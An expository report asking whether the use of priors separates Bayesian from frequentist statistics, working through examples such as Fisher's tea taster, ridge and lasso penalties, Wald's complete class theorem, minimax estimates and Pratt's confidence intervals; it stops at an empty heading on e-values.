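# Do Priors Separate Bayesian from Frequentist Statistics?

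## What a prior is, and the claim that it separates the two schools

Statistical inference uses data to draw conclusions about quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the true effect of a drug. Its two main schools are Bayesian and frequentist. A prior distribution, or prior, is a probability distribution that the analyst assigns to the unknown quantity before using the data at hand. People often distinguish the two schools by saying that Bayesian methods need a prior and frequentist methods do not.

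### From data to a posterior

Both schools start from a model, which is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each possible value of an unknown parameter, usually written θ. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the model, read as a function of θ. Both schools use it, as *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) points out. Its values are probabilities of the same data under different values of θ. They need not add up to one, so the likelihood is not a distribution over θ, though it is easy to mistake for one.

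The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) gives an example that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. A student claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and she gets five cups out of five right. If she is guessing, with a 1/2 chance of being right on each cup, the probability of that result is 1/32, about 3%. If she has an imperfect talent, with a 3/4 chance on each cup, the probability is 243/1024, about 24%. The result is therefore between seven and eight times as probable if she has the talent as it is if she is guessing.

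How probable is it, then, that she has the talent? The likelihood alone doesn't settle this, and Bayes' theorem shows what is missing:

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta}$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior, $p(y \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood of the data $y$, and $p(\theta \mid y)$ is the posterior, the distribution over the unknown quantity given the data. The denominator only makes the posterior add up to one. With a short list of hypotheses, a sum replaces the integral. In the encyclopedia's version, the talent has a prior probability of 1/3, and five correct cups raise it to 243/307, about 79%. With a prior probability of 1/100, the same five cups raise it only to about 7%.

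The theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability, so nobody disputes it. People disagree about where $p(\theta)$ should come from and whether $\theta$ can have a probability at all.

### Error rates, coverage and one measurement

Frequentist statisticians instead work out how often a procedure would lead to a wrong conclusion if people used it over and over, which is the procedure's error rate. Suppose testers across the country call a student talented whenever she gets five cups out of five, and so reject the null hypothesis that she is guessing. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and the testers will make it for about 3% of the students who are guessing, however many talented students there are in the country. So nobody can work out from the 3% alone what share of the students who pass have the talent. That share also depends on how common the talent is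 among all the students tested, which the prior supplied above.

The matching idea for intervals is coverage, which is how often a procedure's intervals contain a given true value over repeated samples. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose coverage is at least 95% whatever the true value is.

This report uses one small example from here on. Let Y be one measurement from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and let the observed value be y = 1.5. The difference Y − θ follows the standard normal distribution for every θ, so it lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of samples. Equivalently, the interval from Y − 1.96 to Y + 1.96 contains θ in 95% of samples. With y = 1.5 the interval is (−0.46, 3.46), and deriving it required no distribution over θ.

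The 95% is a property of the procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on statistics stresses, and does not carry over to the particular interval it produced. On the frequentist view, θ is a fixed number that either lies between −0.46 and 3.46 or doesn't. Many people nonetheless read the interval as having a 95% chance of containing θ, but only a distribution over θ can support that kind of statement.

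A Bayesian with a normal prior for θ, with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplies prior and likelihood:

$$e^{-(1.5-\theta)^2/2} \times e^{-\theta^2/2} \;\propto\; e^{-(\theta-0.75)^2}$$

The right-hand side has the shape of a normal distribution with mean 0.75 and variance 0.5. Its middle 95% runs from −0.64 to 2.14. This is a credible interval, so we can now say directly that, given the model and the prior, θ has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Under the same posterior, the probability that θ is positive is about 86%.

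The credible interval is shorter than the confidence interval and is centered closer to zero. Both differences come from the prior, which has the same effect as a second measurement of 0. Averaging 0 and 1.5 gives 0.75, and averaging two measurements halves the variance. Priors for other models can be interpreted similarly. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, describes the usual prior for the share of patients who respond to a treatment, a Beta distribution with parameters $a_0$ and $b_0$. If $y$ of $n$ patients respond, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters $a_0 + y$ and $b_0 + n - y$, so the prior has the same weight as $a_0 + b_0$ earlier patients.

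The drawback of the shorter interval is that its coverage depends on θ. The procedure that produced (−0.64, 2.14) gives an interval that contains the true value in about 99% of samples if θ = 0, but in only about 41% if θ = 3. Its coverage averages 95% over values of θ drawn from the prior. So it works as a 95% interval for someone who trusts the prior, but not for someone who wants 95% coverage even if θ = 3.

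Another option is a flat prior, which has constant density over the whole line. Its total mass is infinite, so it is improper and not strictly a probability distribution, but Bayes' theorem still gives a usable posterior, which is normal with mean 1.5 and variance 1. The 95% credible interval is (−0.46, 3.46). This matches the confidence interval, but the 95% is now the probability that θ lies in the interval given this one measurement. Whether or not flat priors are a good choice in general, this example shows that readers cannot tell from an interval's endpoints alone whether a prior was used.

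With more data, the two intervals get closer even under the normal prior. A hundred measurements with an average of 1.5 give a confidence interval of (1.30, 1.70) and a credible interval of (1.29, 1.68). Helland, Hjort and Taraldsen (2026), in *Philosophical Foundations of Statistics*, observe that the two schools often reach similar results, and that statisticians now see the struggle between them as less severe than before about 2000. In small samples, though, the choice of prior can still determine the answer.

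### Two readings of probability

The two kinds of interval rest on different accounts of what a probability is. On the frequency reading, the probability of an outcome is the proportion of times it occurs in a long series of similar events. A coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads if half of a long run of tosses come up heads. Richard von Mises gave this idea its first rigorous form. It suits measurements and coin tosses, which people can repeat, but it seems not to suit hypotheses. The mean θ has one fixed value, and the student either has the talent or doesn't. A frequentist who holds to this reading therefore assigns probabilities to data but not to parameters.

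On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief. Augustus De Morgan described it this way in 1847, and in the twentieth century Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied degrees of belief to betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a person's degree of belief in an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. These prices must not expose the person to a sure loss. Suppose someone prices a bet on horse A at 0.50, on horse B at 0.40, and on "A or B" at 0.80. A bookmaker can sell them the first two bets for 0.90 and buy the third from them for 0.80. Whichever horse wins, the payouts cancel, and the bookmaker keeps 0.10. Prices that rule out a sure loss are called coherent, and they obey the rules of probability. This account doesn't require events to be repeatable, so θ can have a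 probability too.

A statistician can use a prior without reading probability as belief, even if the two usually go together. The encyclopedia's entry on statistics calls the match between readings of probability and schools of statistics "far from exact", and the tea example shows why. If one student in a hundred has the talent, then 1/100 is a frequency, and it is also the prior that a Bayesian would use for a student picked at random. Posteriors can be read as frequencies too. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) describes a procedure that repeatedly draws a parameter from the prior and then draws data from the model with that parameter. Among the rounds whose data match the observed data, the proportion with θ in a given range is the posterior probability of that range.

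### The claim and its critics

Researchers still make the usual claim that priors separate the two schools. In *Many Wrongs Make a Right*, Alvarez, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) call frequentist inference "definitionally prior-free", while Bayesian inference needs a prior over every parameter. They are particle physicists who want to estimate what fraction of a mixed set of collisions comes from the process of interest when none of their simulations is quite right. They try both a frequentist and a Bayesian fit. They think the prior makes the Bayesian fit more stable when data are scarce, but also biases the result towards the prior.

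Their frequentist fit combines M weighted simulations, and it also pulls the weights toward a preset value. The quantity it minimises includes a penalty that grows with the squared distance of each weight from 1/M. The physicists added the penalty because, when the fraction is close to zero or one, some of the weights drop out of the model and the large-sample formulas for uncertainty break down. They acknowledge that it will somewhat affect the result, but the effect shrinks as data accumulate, and making the penalty ten times weaker or stronger left the results qualitatively similar. Multiplied by the number of collisions, the penalty equals, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of a normal density with mean 1/M and variance 1. A Bayesian who put that prior on the weights and looked for the peak of the posterior would add the same term. Whether the fit is prior-free therefore depends on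 whether any term with the algebra of a prior counts as one, or only a distribution that the analyst uses as a distribution.

Others deny the claim outright. In *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, Rovetta (2026) calls the contrast a "wrong opposition", arguing that frequentists also make prior commitments but don't write them down. Before computing a P-value (the probability, under a model and a hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed), an analyst has to choose one of many available models, and chooses it because it seems credible enough for the purpose. Rovetta expresses this as a requirement that the model's prior credibility exceed some threshold, which analysts usually leave unstated.

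This seems right about the commitment, but it uses the word "prior" too broadly. A Bayesian also has to choose a model, and then adds a distribution over θ. Rovetta describes Bayesian methods this way, as conventional methods with further assumptions in the form of priors over parameters. So the two schools still differ in their use of a distribution over θ.

Ji also calls it a misconception that frequentist practice is "prior-free", and points to how people plan clinical trials. To decide how many patients to enrol, a statistician must guess how often the event of interest will occur without the treatment and set a target for the size of the effect. Both usually come from earlier studies and expert judgment. Ji is right about planning, but in a standard trial the Type I error rate of the final test doesn't depend on the guess. A bad guess instead makes the study too small to detect the effect,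 or wastefully large.

The two sides are partly talking past each other, because "Bayesians need a prior and frequentists don't" packs several claims into one sentence. There are at least four, and any of them could fail while the others stand:

1. Every Bayesian method needs a prior. Official definitions build this in: the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2026, which Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* (2026) quotes, describes a Bayesian analysis as one that combines study data with a prior. What remains open is how much of a prior is left when a formula produces it and nobody believes it, or when the analyst estimates it from the very data under study.

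2. No frequentist method uses a prior. The confidence interval for θ above uses none. But an error rate is a property of a procedure, however its inventor came by it, and Helland and colleagues note that Bayesian methods can be a source of frequentist procedures, in certain cases optimal ones.

3. Every method belongs to one school. Liddle (2009), in *Statistical methods for cosmological parameter selection and estimation*, reports a common habit of counting any method that isn't Bayesian as frequentist. Helland and colleagues count three modes of inference, the third being fiducial inference, which produces a distribution over θ without a prior, and the statistician Ryan Martin argues that the two labels do not exhaust the possibilities.

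4. Every problem either supplies a prior or supplies none. A tester who knows only that fewer than one student in ten has the talent is in neither position. That is too little to fix $p(\theta)$ in Bayes' theorem, and it would be odd to throw it away.

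## Where priors enter frequentist statistics

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no frequentist method uses a prior, and medical screening supplies one.

### Priors that are known frequencies

Suppose that 1% of the people who attend a screening have a certain disease. The test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and for 9% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. So do about 89 of the 990 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 9% chance of being ill:

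$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.99} \approx 0.092$$

This is Bayes' theorem, and the 1% is a prior. It is the doctor's probability, before seeing the result, that this person is ill. It is also a frequency, which a health service can find by counting. Every number in the calculation is a proportion of people, so a frequentist has no reason to object. The doctor must still judge whether this patient resembles a random attender, since 1% would be the wrong frequency for a patient with symptoms. If half the attenders were ill, the same positive result would mean a 91% chance of illness.

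Fisher, who argued against Bayesians for decades, accepted this kind of calculation. In a 1956 book he discussed a black mouse whose parents each carry one gene for brown fur. Black is dominant, so by Mendel's laws a third of the black offspring of such parents carry no brown gene, and two thirds carry one. To find out which kind this mouse is, a breeder mates it with a brown mouse. If the black mouse carries the brown gene, each of its young is black with probability 1/2. Otherwise all of them are black. After seven young, all black, the probability that it carries no brown gene has risen from 1/3 to 64/65. Fisher thought that a breeder who knows the parents should use Bayes' theorem, but that one who doesn't know where the mouse came from has no such prior and would be wrong to reason as if there were one.

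Jerzy Neyman, who founded the frequentist theory of testing with Egon Pearson, held much the same view. In 1937 he accepted that Bayes' theorem solves the problem when a parameter varies at random with a known distribution, but he thought statisticians usually don't know the distribution. He and Pearson therefore looked for statements about data that would hold whatever the prior probabilities were. Neyman's *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977) traced both theories in its title to events in nature whose long-run frequencies appear stable. One of his examples is the insurance company, which needs tables of mortality and sickness to do business. A mortality table gives an insurer a probability of death for new customers before anyone examines them, much as the 1% does for the doctor.

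So frequentists do use priors when they have a frequency to put in. Their quarrel is with priors that have no such backing.

### Guesses in the planning of a study

For a new treatment there is usually no known frequency of effects, so the people who plan a trial have to guess. Their guesses usually enter through power, which is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis if the effect has a given size. Suppose a trial compares average blood pressure in two equal groups and uses a standard test with a 5% Type I error rate. For 80% power, the number of patients in each group has to be about

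$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference the drug makes and σ is the standard deviation between patients. The planners know neither. If they guess a difference of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10, they need 63 patients per group.

If the standard deviation is really 14, the power of this trial is about 52%. If the guess about the standard deviation was right but the drug makes a difference of 3 points, the power is 39%. The Type I error rate stays at 5% in both cases.

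Ji complains that beliefs anchor a design of this kind without anyone representing them mathematically or carrying their uncertainty through the calculation. This is a fair description of the formula above, into which the planners put a single value of δ as if they were sure of it. They can do better by giving δ a prior and averaging the power over it. Statisticians call the result assurance:

$$\text{assurance} = \int \text{power}(\delta)\; p(\delta)\, d\delta$$

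Suppose the planners' prior for δ is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 3. The assurance of a trial with 63 patients per group, counting only significant results in the drug's favor, is then about 67%. It is lower than 80% because power can't rise above 100%, so the cases where the drug works better than expected don't make up for those where it works worse. Enrolling more patients raises the assurance, but never above 95%, the prior probability that the drug lowers blood pressure.

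Here $p(\delta)$ is a prior in the full sense. It is a distribution over an unknown quantity, someone settles on it before the data exist, and the calculation averages over it. But once the trial is over, the statistician can put the prior aside and run the ordinary test, whose 5% Type I error rate holds even if the prior was absurd. The same trial is then Bayesian in its planning and frequentist in its analysis. (The FDA's 2026 draft guidance goes further, according to Ji, and lets a company and the agency agree on assurance as a target instead of a Type I error rate.)

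### Penalties with the algebra of a prior

A prior for planning is in plain view. In regression it can be harder to tell whether there is one. Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors, and the unknown weights are the coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_p$. The method of least squares picks the coefficients that minimise $S(\beta)$, the sum of the squared prediction errors. With many predictors and few data, these estimates swing widely from sample to sample. Two popular remedies, called ridge regression and the lasso, add a penalty for large coefficients:

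$$\text{ridge: } S(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2 \qquad\qquad \text{lasso: } S(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The number λ sets how strong the penalty is. Neither formula mentions a distribution over β.

Now suppose that the errors are normal with variance σ², and that a Bayesian gives each coefficient its own normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ². Up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the posterior is

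$$\frac{S(\beta)}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sum_j \beta_j^2}{2\tau^2}$$

The peak of the posterior, or its mode, is the point where this expression is smallest. Multiplying the expression by 2σ² leaves the mode unchanged and gives the ridge formula with λ = σ²/τ². For the lasso, the matching prior is a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-|\beta_j|/b}$ and has a sharp peak at zero. The same steps give λ = 2σ²/b.

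For the single measurement of 1.5 from the previous section, ridge with λ = 1 minimises $(1.5-\theta)^2 + \theta^2$ and gives 0.75, matching the center of the posterior under the normal prior with variance 1. The lasso with λ = 2 gives 0.5.

Someone who runs a ridge regression need not call herself a Bayesian. In the blog post *An economist wrote in*, the statistician Andrew Gelman imagines a Ms. Bayesian whose evil twin does everything she does but talks about regularizers instead of priors. Anyone can call a summary of a posterior an estimator and declare the analysis non-Bayesian. Gelman thinks the label doesn't really matter, except that the twin may have a harder time justifying her choices, because she can't appeal to a model that generates the parameters. One reader replied that it isn't always clear which twin is copying the other, since some Bayesians seem to have adopted the Laplace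 prior only after the lasso had proved useful.

Most lasso users, however, reproduce only the peak of the Bayesian posterior rather than the whole analysis. Under the Laplace prior that matches λ = 2, the posterior for the single measurement has its mode at 0.5 but its mean at about 0.81. A Bayesian who wanted the smallest expected squared error would report 0.81. If the measurement had been 0.8, the lasso estimate would have been exactly zero, although the posterior gives zero probability to θ being exactly zero. People often choose the lasso because it sets coefficients to zero, which drops predictors from the model.

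In the discussion under Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), a reader pointed out that the lasso is a posterior mode. Steinhardt replied that the mode is useless as a summary here, since the estimate has many zeros and the posterior rules such solutions out. The reader responded that physical quantities are rarely exactly zero, so a Bayesian might be content with many coefficients near zero, and might use the Laplace prior as a stand-in for one that has a lump of probability at zero but is much harder to compute with. A Bayesian could use the lasso for that reason, but most people who use it have a different one.

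They also tend to choose λ by cross-validation: they hide part of the data, fit the model to the rest and keep the λ that best predicts the hidden part. This λ depends on the data, so they don't fix the matching distribution for β beforehand.

In his replies, Gelman asks why frequentists are happy to take a mode but not to average over the distribution. He guesses that they want all conclusions to come from the data at hand. The maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the data most probable, needs no prior, whereas an average over θ always needs weights. With a flat prior, the posterior mode and the maximum likelihood estimate are equal, which has caused confusion since the method began. The young Fisher used the phrase "inverse probability", the old name for Bayesian reasoning, but according to the statistician A. W. F. Edwards in *Three Contributions to the History of Statistics*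 (1994), he understood in 1912 that the quantity he was maximising was not an ordinary probability.

A penalty can carry the same information as a prior. Richard McElreath, another of Gelman's readers, describes colleagues who assume that certain correlations in their models are zero because the software won't converge otherwise, and calls this "covert regularization". It has the same effect as a very strong prior with all its mass on zero. But these colleagues, like users of the lasso, use only the pull toward zero and don't go on to use the distribution to state a probability that a coefficient lies in some range.

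### Wald's complete class theorem

Ridge and lasso each correspond to a particular prior. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proved a much more general result, which some Bayesians take to show that every sensible frequentist method corresponds to some prior.

In Wald's theory, a decision rule turns data into an action, such as an estimate or a decision to reject a hypothesis, and a loss function measures how bad each action is for each true value of θ. A rule's risk at a given θ is its average loss over repeated samples. These definitions don't require a prior. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher for any θ and lower for at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. A rule is Bayes for a given prior if it has the lowest average risk, weighted by that prior.

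The students who taste tea can illustrate this. Each student is either guessing, with a 1/2 chance on each cup, or has the talent, with a 3/4 chance. Let a wrong verdict cost 1 and a right one nothing, so that the risk is simply the error rate. Three possible rules compare as follows:

| Call her talented if she gets | Error rate if she is guessing | Error rate if she has the talent | Bayes for a prior probability of talent between |
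|---|---|---|---|
| five out of five | 3% | 76% | 12% and 28% |
| four or more | 19% | 37% | 28% and 54% |
| three or more | 50% | 10% | 54% and 78% |

All three are admissible, because no rule lowers one of their error rates without raising the other. The last column comes from Bayes' theorem. Getting five cups right multiplies the odds of talent by 7.6, and getting four right by 2.5. If the prior probability of talent is between 12% and 28%, five correct cups raise it above one half but four don't, so a Bayesian would use the first rule.

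Wald showed that this is no accident. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the proof for the case where θ has only k possible values. Each rule then has k risks, one for each value of θ, which are its coordinates in a k-dimensional space. For the tea rules, this space is a plane with one error rate on each axis. A tester can achieve any point on the straight line between two rules by tossing a suitably biased coin to choose between them, so the set of achievable points is convex (it has no dents or holes). The set stays convex when we add every point that is at least as bad as an achievable one in all k risks.

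An admissible rule has to lie on the boundary of this enlarged set, since from an interior point one could lower all the risks at once. At any boundary point of a convex set, there is a straight line, or in higher dimensions a flat surface, that touches the set there and leaves all of it on one side. In symbols, there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, not all zero, for which the admissible rule δ* satisfies

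$$\sum_{j} w_j\, R(\theta_j, \delta^*) \;\le\; \sum_{j} w_j\, R(\theta_j, \delta) \quad \text{for every rule } \delta$$

where R is the risk. None of the weights can be negative. The enlarged set contains points where the risk at $\theta_j$ is as large as one likes, and a negative weight there would make the sum fall below its supposed minimum. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to one, and they are then a prior for which δ* is Bayes.

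The converse holds if the prior gives some probability to every value of θ, because a rule that dominated the Bayes rule would then have a lower average risk. A prior that gives no probability to some value can lead to an inadmissible rule, because the risk at that value doesn't affect the average.

When θ can take infinitely many values, the theorem needs more conditions. The version in Polson and Zantedeschi assumes that the possible parameters and actions form compact sets (roughly, bounded sets that include their edges), that the set of rules is also compact, and that the loss doesn't jump upward at a limit. The conclusion is slightly weaker, in that every admissible rule is either Bayes for some prior or a limit of Bayes rules.

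Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, stress that without compactness or continuity some admissible rules are not Bayes. The simplest case is the single measurement Y, whose unknown mean θ can be anywhere on the line. Using Y itself as the estimate is admissible for squared error, but it comes from the flat improper prior and not from any proper one. (With three or more means to estimate together, the raw measurements are not admissible, because the James–Stein estimator dominates them.) Duanmu and colleagues restore the link between admissible and Bayes rules by letting priors assign infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. In their setting, an admissible rule is always Bayes for a prior that gives every value of θ at least an infinitesimal probability. Such priors are even further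 from any that a person could hold.

### The minimax estimate of a proportion

Frequentists sometimes go looking for these priors on purpose. A minimax rule is one that makes the highest risk, over all values of θ, as low as possible. Let X be the number of successes in n independent trials, each with an unknown probability p of success, and let the loss be the squared error of the estimate. The obvious estimate is the sample proportion X/n, which has risk p(1 − p)/n. The minimax estimate is

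$$\hat p = \frac{X + \sqrt n/2}{n + \sqrt n}$$

Its risk is its variance plus the square of its bias:

$$\frac{n\,p(1-p) + n\left(\tfrac12 - p\right)^2}{(n+\sqrt n)^2} = \frac{1}{4(\sqrt n+1)^2}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain p, because p(1 − p) and (½ − p)² always add to ¼. For n = 100 the risk is 0.00207 for every p. The risk of the sample proportion reaches 0.0025 at p = ½ but is lower than 0.00207 when p is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. At p = 0.05, the sample proportion's risk is less than a quarter of the minimax risk.

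A Beta prior with both parameters equal to √n/2 shows why no rule can have a lower maximum. For n = 100, this prior is Beta(5, 5). By the previous section's result for Beta priors, it works like five extra successes and five extra failures, so the posterior mean is (X + 5)/110, which is the minimax estimate. A posterior mean has the lowest average squared error under its prior, and here that average is 0.00207. A rule with risk below 0.00207 for every p would have a lower average, which is impossible.

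Beta(5, 5) is called a least favorable prior because it maximizes the lowest achievable average risk. An opponent who wanted the statistician to do badly would choose it, and nobody has to believe it. Researchers still use such priors to prove that a rule is minimax. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* concerns the choice between several treatments after a single trial, where the loss is the regret from missing the best one. Its 2025 proof sets up a least favorable prior, shows that the proposed rule is the only Bayes rule for it, and concludes that the rule is both minimax and admissible. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) gets a least favorable prior from Wald's theorems, then averages it with its mirror image around zero to get a symmetric one that is also least favorable. This averaging is a valid step in a proof, though it would be a very odd way to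 treat a belief.

The subjective Bayesian Bruno de Finetti called the minimax rule "quite untenable". Neyman replied that he and Pearson had never treated it as dogma. They had devised a minimax test for the particular case where errors cause losses and the person who bears them wants to limit the worst loss.

### Does matching a Bayes rule mean using a prior?

The complete class theorem suggests an argument, which van Rooyen (2025) makes explicitly in *On Experiments*, that picking an admissible algorithm is equivalent to picking a prior. If so, frequentists have been picking priors all along without admitting it. This conclusion is reasonable if the decision maker represents uncertainty about θ by a probability distribution and minimises expected loss, as van Rooyen assumes from the start. Frequentists reject that assumption, and without it the argument has several gaps.

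The decision rule doesn't determine the prior. Passing only the students who get five cups out of five is Bayes for prior probabilities of talent of both 12% and 28%. If wrongly calling a guesser talented is ten times as bad as missing a talented student, the same rule is Bayes for prior probabilities between 57% and 80%. So a tester who uses it may think talent is rare, or may think it is common but be especially averse to false alarms. The theorem supplies weights that combine how probable each value of θ is with how much errors at that value matter.

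The matching prior can also change with the sample size. For the minimax estimate, it is Beta(5, 5) with 100 trials and Beta(50, 50) with 10,000. Beta(50, 50) puts about 95% of its mass between 0.4 and 0.6, but planning a larger study doesn't make anyone more certain that p is near ½. Polson and Zantedeschi note that a sequence of rules can be admissible at every sample size even if no single prior produces the whole sequence.

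The prior that matches a frequentist estimator can be strange, as the sample proportion shows. For squared error, the sample proportion is admissible, and it is also Bayes if p can be anything from 0 to 1 inclusive. But it is Bayes only for priors that put all their mass on p = 0 and p = 1. If a prior gave any probability to values in between, the posterior mean after no successes would be above zero, whereas the sample proportion is zero. People who report that 30 of 100 patients recovered, and estimate the recovery rate at 30%, plainly don't believe that the rate must be 0% or 100%, since their data rule out both.

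Admissibility is also a very weak requirement. A rule that ignores the data and always estimates p as ½ is admissible, because its risk is zero when p is ½, while any other rule sometimes gives a different answer and so has positive risk there. This constant rule is the Bayes rule for a prior that puts all its probability on ½. A rule can also be admissible under one loss and inadmissible under another. The sample proportion is admissible under squared error, but Polson and Zantedeschi consider using it to forecast the next outcome when the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. If the data contain no successes, the forecast probability of a success is zero, and the loss is infinite if one occurs. Adding half a success and half a failure to the counts produces a forecast that dominates the sample proportion for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

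Finally, many frequentists want intervals with 95% coverage or tests with a 5% Type I error rate, rather than procedures that minimise an average loss. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that a procedure can meet such criteria without being admissible in Wald's sense, and vice versa. The reader who defended the frequentist side under Gelman's post made a related point about the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. One can work out a prior for the bootstrap, but it looks peculiar. People use the method because in large samples it gives intervals with roughly the right coverage under weak assumptions, which the prior doesn't explain.

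Steinhardt argued that the complete class theorem is little use as advice, because it doesn't specify which of the many Bayes rules to adopt, and some of them are terrible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, replied in the comments that Bayesianism was meant as a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox, and that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He admitted that of the theorems he relied on, he understood this one least, but he thought it did reveal something wrong with the answers of non-Bayesian rules. Another reader argued that if there is a better Bayesian method for every non-Bayesian one, the best method of all must be Bayesian.

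Steinhardt answered that the best technique may well be Bayesian even if the advice "be Bayesian" isn't enough to find it. Someone who uses a minimax rule may end up with the same estimate as someone with a Beta(5, 5) prior, but they got there by following the advice "play the minimax decision rule". I think this is right about where the method comes from.

 It leaves Yudkowsky's point standing, since a Bayesian can still use the prior to explain when the estimate will do well.

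Steinhardt first stated the theorem as saying that every non-Bayesian method is strictly worse than some Bayesian one. Other readers pointed out that a rule that isn't Bayes may do worse in only some possible worlds, and Steinhardt accepted the correction. One reader described the Bayes rules as the frontier on which one can't lower the risk in any world without raising it in another. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one point on this frontier to another.

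Readers also disagreed about whether there is always a Bayesian explanation. One pointed to FCI, an algorithm that infers causal structure by testing which variables are independent of each other. This reader said that for some structures with continuous variables, nobody knows how to write down the likelihood, so a Bayesian can't begin. Another reader sketched a prior for four yes-or-no variables and conceded that the computation would be painful. The two never settled the continuous case.

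The better argument for looking at the matching prior is practical. In an article he quotes under his post, Gelman recommends translating classical procedures into Bayesian models because doing so can lead people to criticize and improve the procedures. For example, with 10,000 trials, the minimax estimate's matching prior is Beta(50, 50), a sign that the estimate favors values of p near ½. Indeed, its risk is lower than the sample proportion's only when p is between about 0.43 and 0.57, and by 2% at most. A frequentist who learns this can go back to the sample proportion without adopting a prior.

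## Priors that sharpen a method without carrying its guarantee

Trial planners can use a prior to choose a sample size and then leave the prior out of the final test. Some frequentist methods keep the prior in the final formula, but their coverage or error rate is the same whichever prior the user supplies. A bad prior therefore makes the result less informative but doesn't make the guarantee false. Such methods exist for intervals, tests and forecasts.

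### Pratt's confidence intervals

For the single measurement of 1.5, the standard normal prior gave a shorter interval but reduced coverage for some values of θ. In papers from 1961 and 1963, the statistician John Pratt showed how to use the same prior without losing any coverage. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) explains his construction through hypothesis tests.

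To build a 95% confidence interval from tests, a statistician tests every possible value of θ at the 5% level and keeps the values that the tests don't reject. The test of the true value wrongly rejects it in 5% of samples, so the interval contains it in the other 95%. This holds even if the tests take different forms for different values. The ordinary interval uses tests that reject a value when the measurement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above or below it. These tests split the 5% error equally between the two sides, whereas Pratt used the prior to choose the split for each value.

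He wanted the interval to be as short as possible on average, if θ comes from the prior. An interval's width is the total length of the values it keeps, so its average width is

$$\int \Pr(\text{the test of } t \text{ does not reject})\; dt$$

where t runs over all possible values of θ. The probability here is for a measurement whose θ comes from the prior, which makes Y normal with mean 0 and variance 2. To minimise the integral, each 5% test must be as likely as possible to reject when Y has this distribution. The best such test, by a standard result of Neyman and Pearson, rejects t where this density is largest relative to the density of Y under θ = t. In the example, that ratio grows with the distance between Y and 2t.

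The test of the value 1 therefore rejects when Y is far from 2, specifically below −0.65 or above 4.65. If θ is 1, Y falls below −0.65 with probability 4.99% and above 4.65 with probability 0.01%. Almost all of the test's error comes from low measurements because someone with this prior expects Y to be near zero.

For y = 1.5, Pratt's interval is (−0.26, 3.14). It is 13% shorter than the ordinary interval. The table compares the three procedures for a true value that the prior expects and for one that it doesn't:

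| 95% interval | Coverage if θ = 0 | Coverage if θ = 3 | Average width if θ = 0 | Average width if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 95% | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Bayesian | 99% | 41% | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Pratt's | 95% | 95% | 3.34 | 4.25 |

Pratt's interval has an average width of 3.44 under the prior, a 12% reduction. But someone who believes the prior would give (−0.26, 3.14) only a 92% probability of containing θ, so coverage and posterior probability still differ even though the formula uses the prior.

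A badly wrong prior can make an interval much wider. If the measurement had been 10, the ordinary interval would run from 8.04 to 11.96, and Pratt's from 2.79 to 11.64. Cortinovis and Caron (2025), in *FAB-PPI*, avoid this with a prior that has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. When the measurement is far from zero, their interval goes back to the ordinary one. They combine a few measured outcomes with many machine-learning predictions, and the prior describes the predictions' average error, which they expect to be usually small but sometimes large.

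Pratt assumed the variance was known. Yu and Hoff extended the method to unknown variances and to multiple groups, where data from the other groups can supply the prior. They used radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties, and estimated a prior for each county from the other counties. Since that estimate is independent of the county's own data, coverage stays at exactly 95%, provided the measurements within each county are normal. Their intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones in 77 of the 82 counties with more than one home.

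They then simulated 10,000 data sets, using the observed county averages and variances as the true ones. The average widths were 2.28 for the ordinary intervals and 1.60 for theirs. Standard intervals built by estimating a prior and then applying Bayes' theorem had almost the same average width, 1.61, but their coverage ranged from about 91% to 98% across counties.

### E-values

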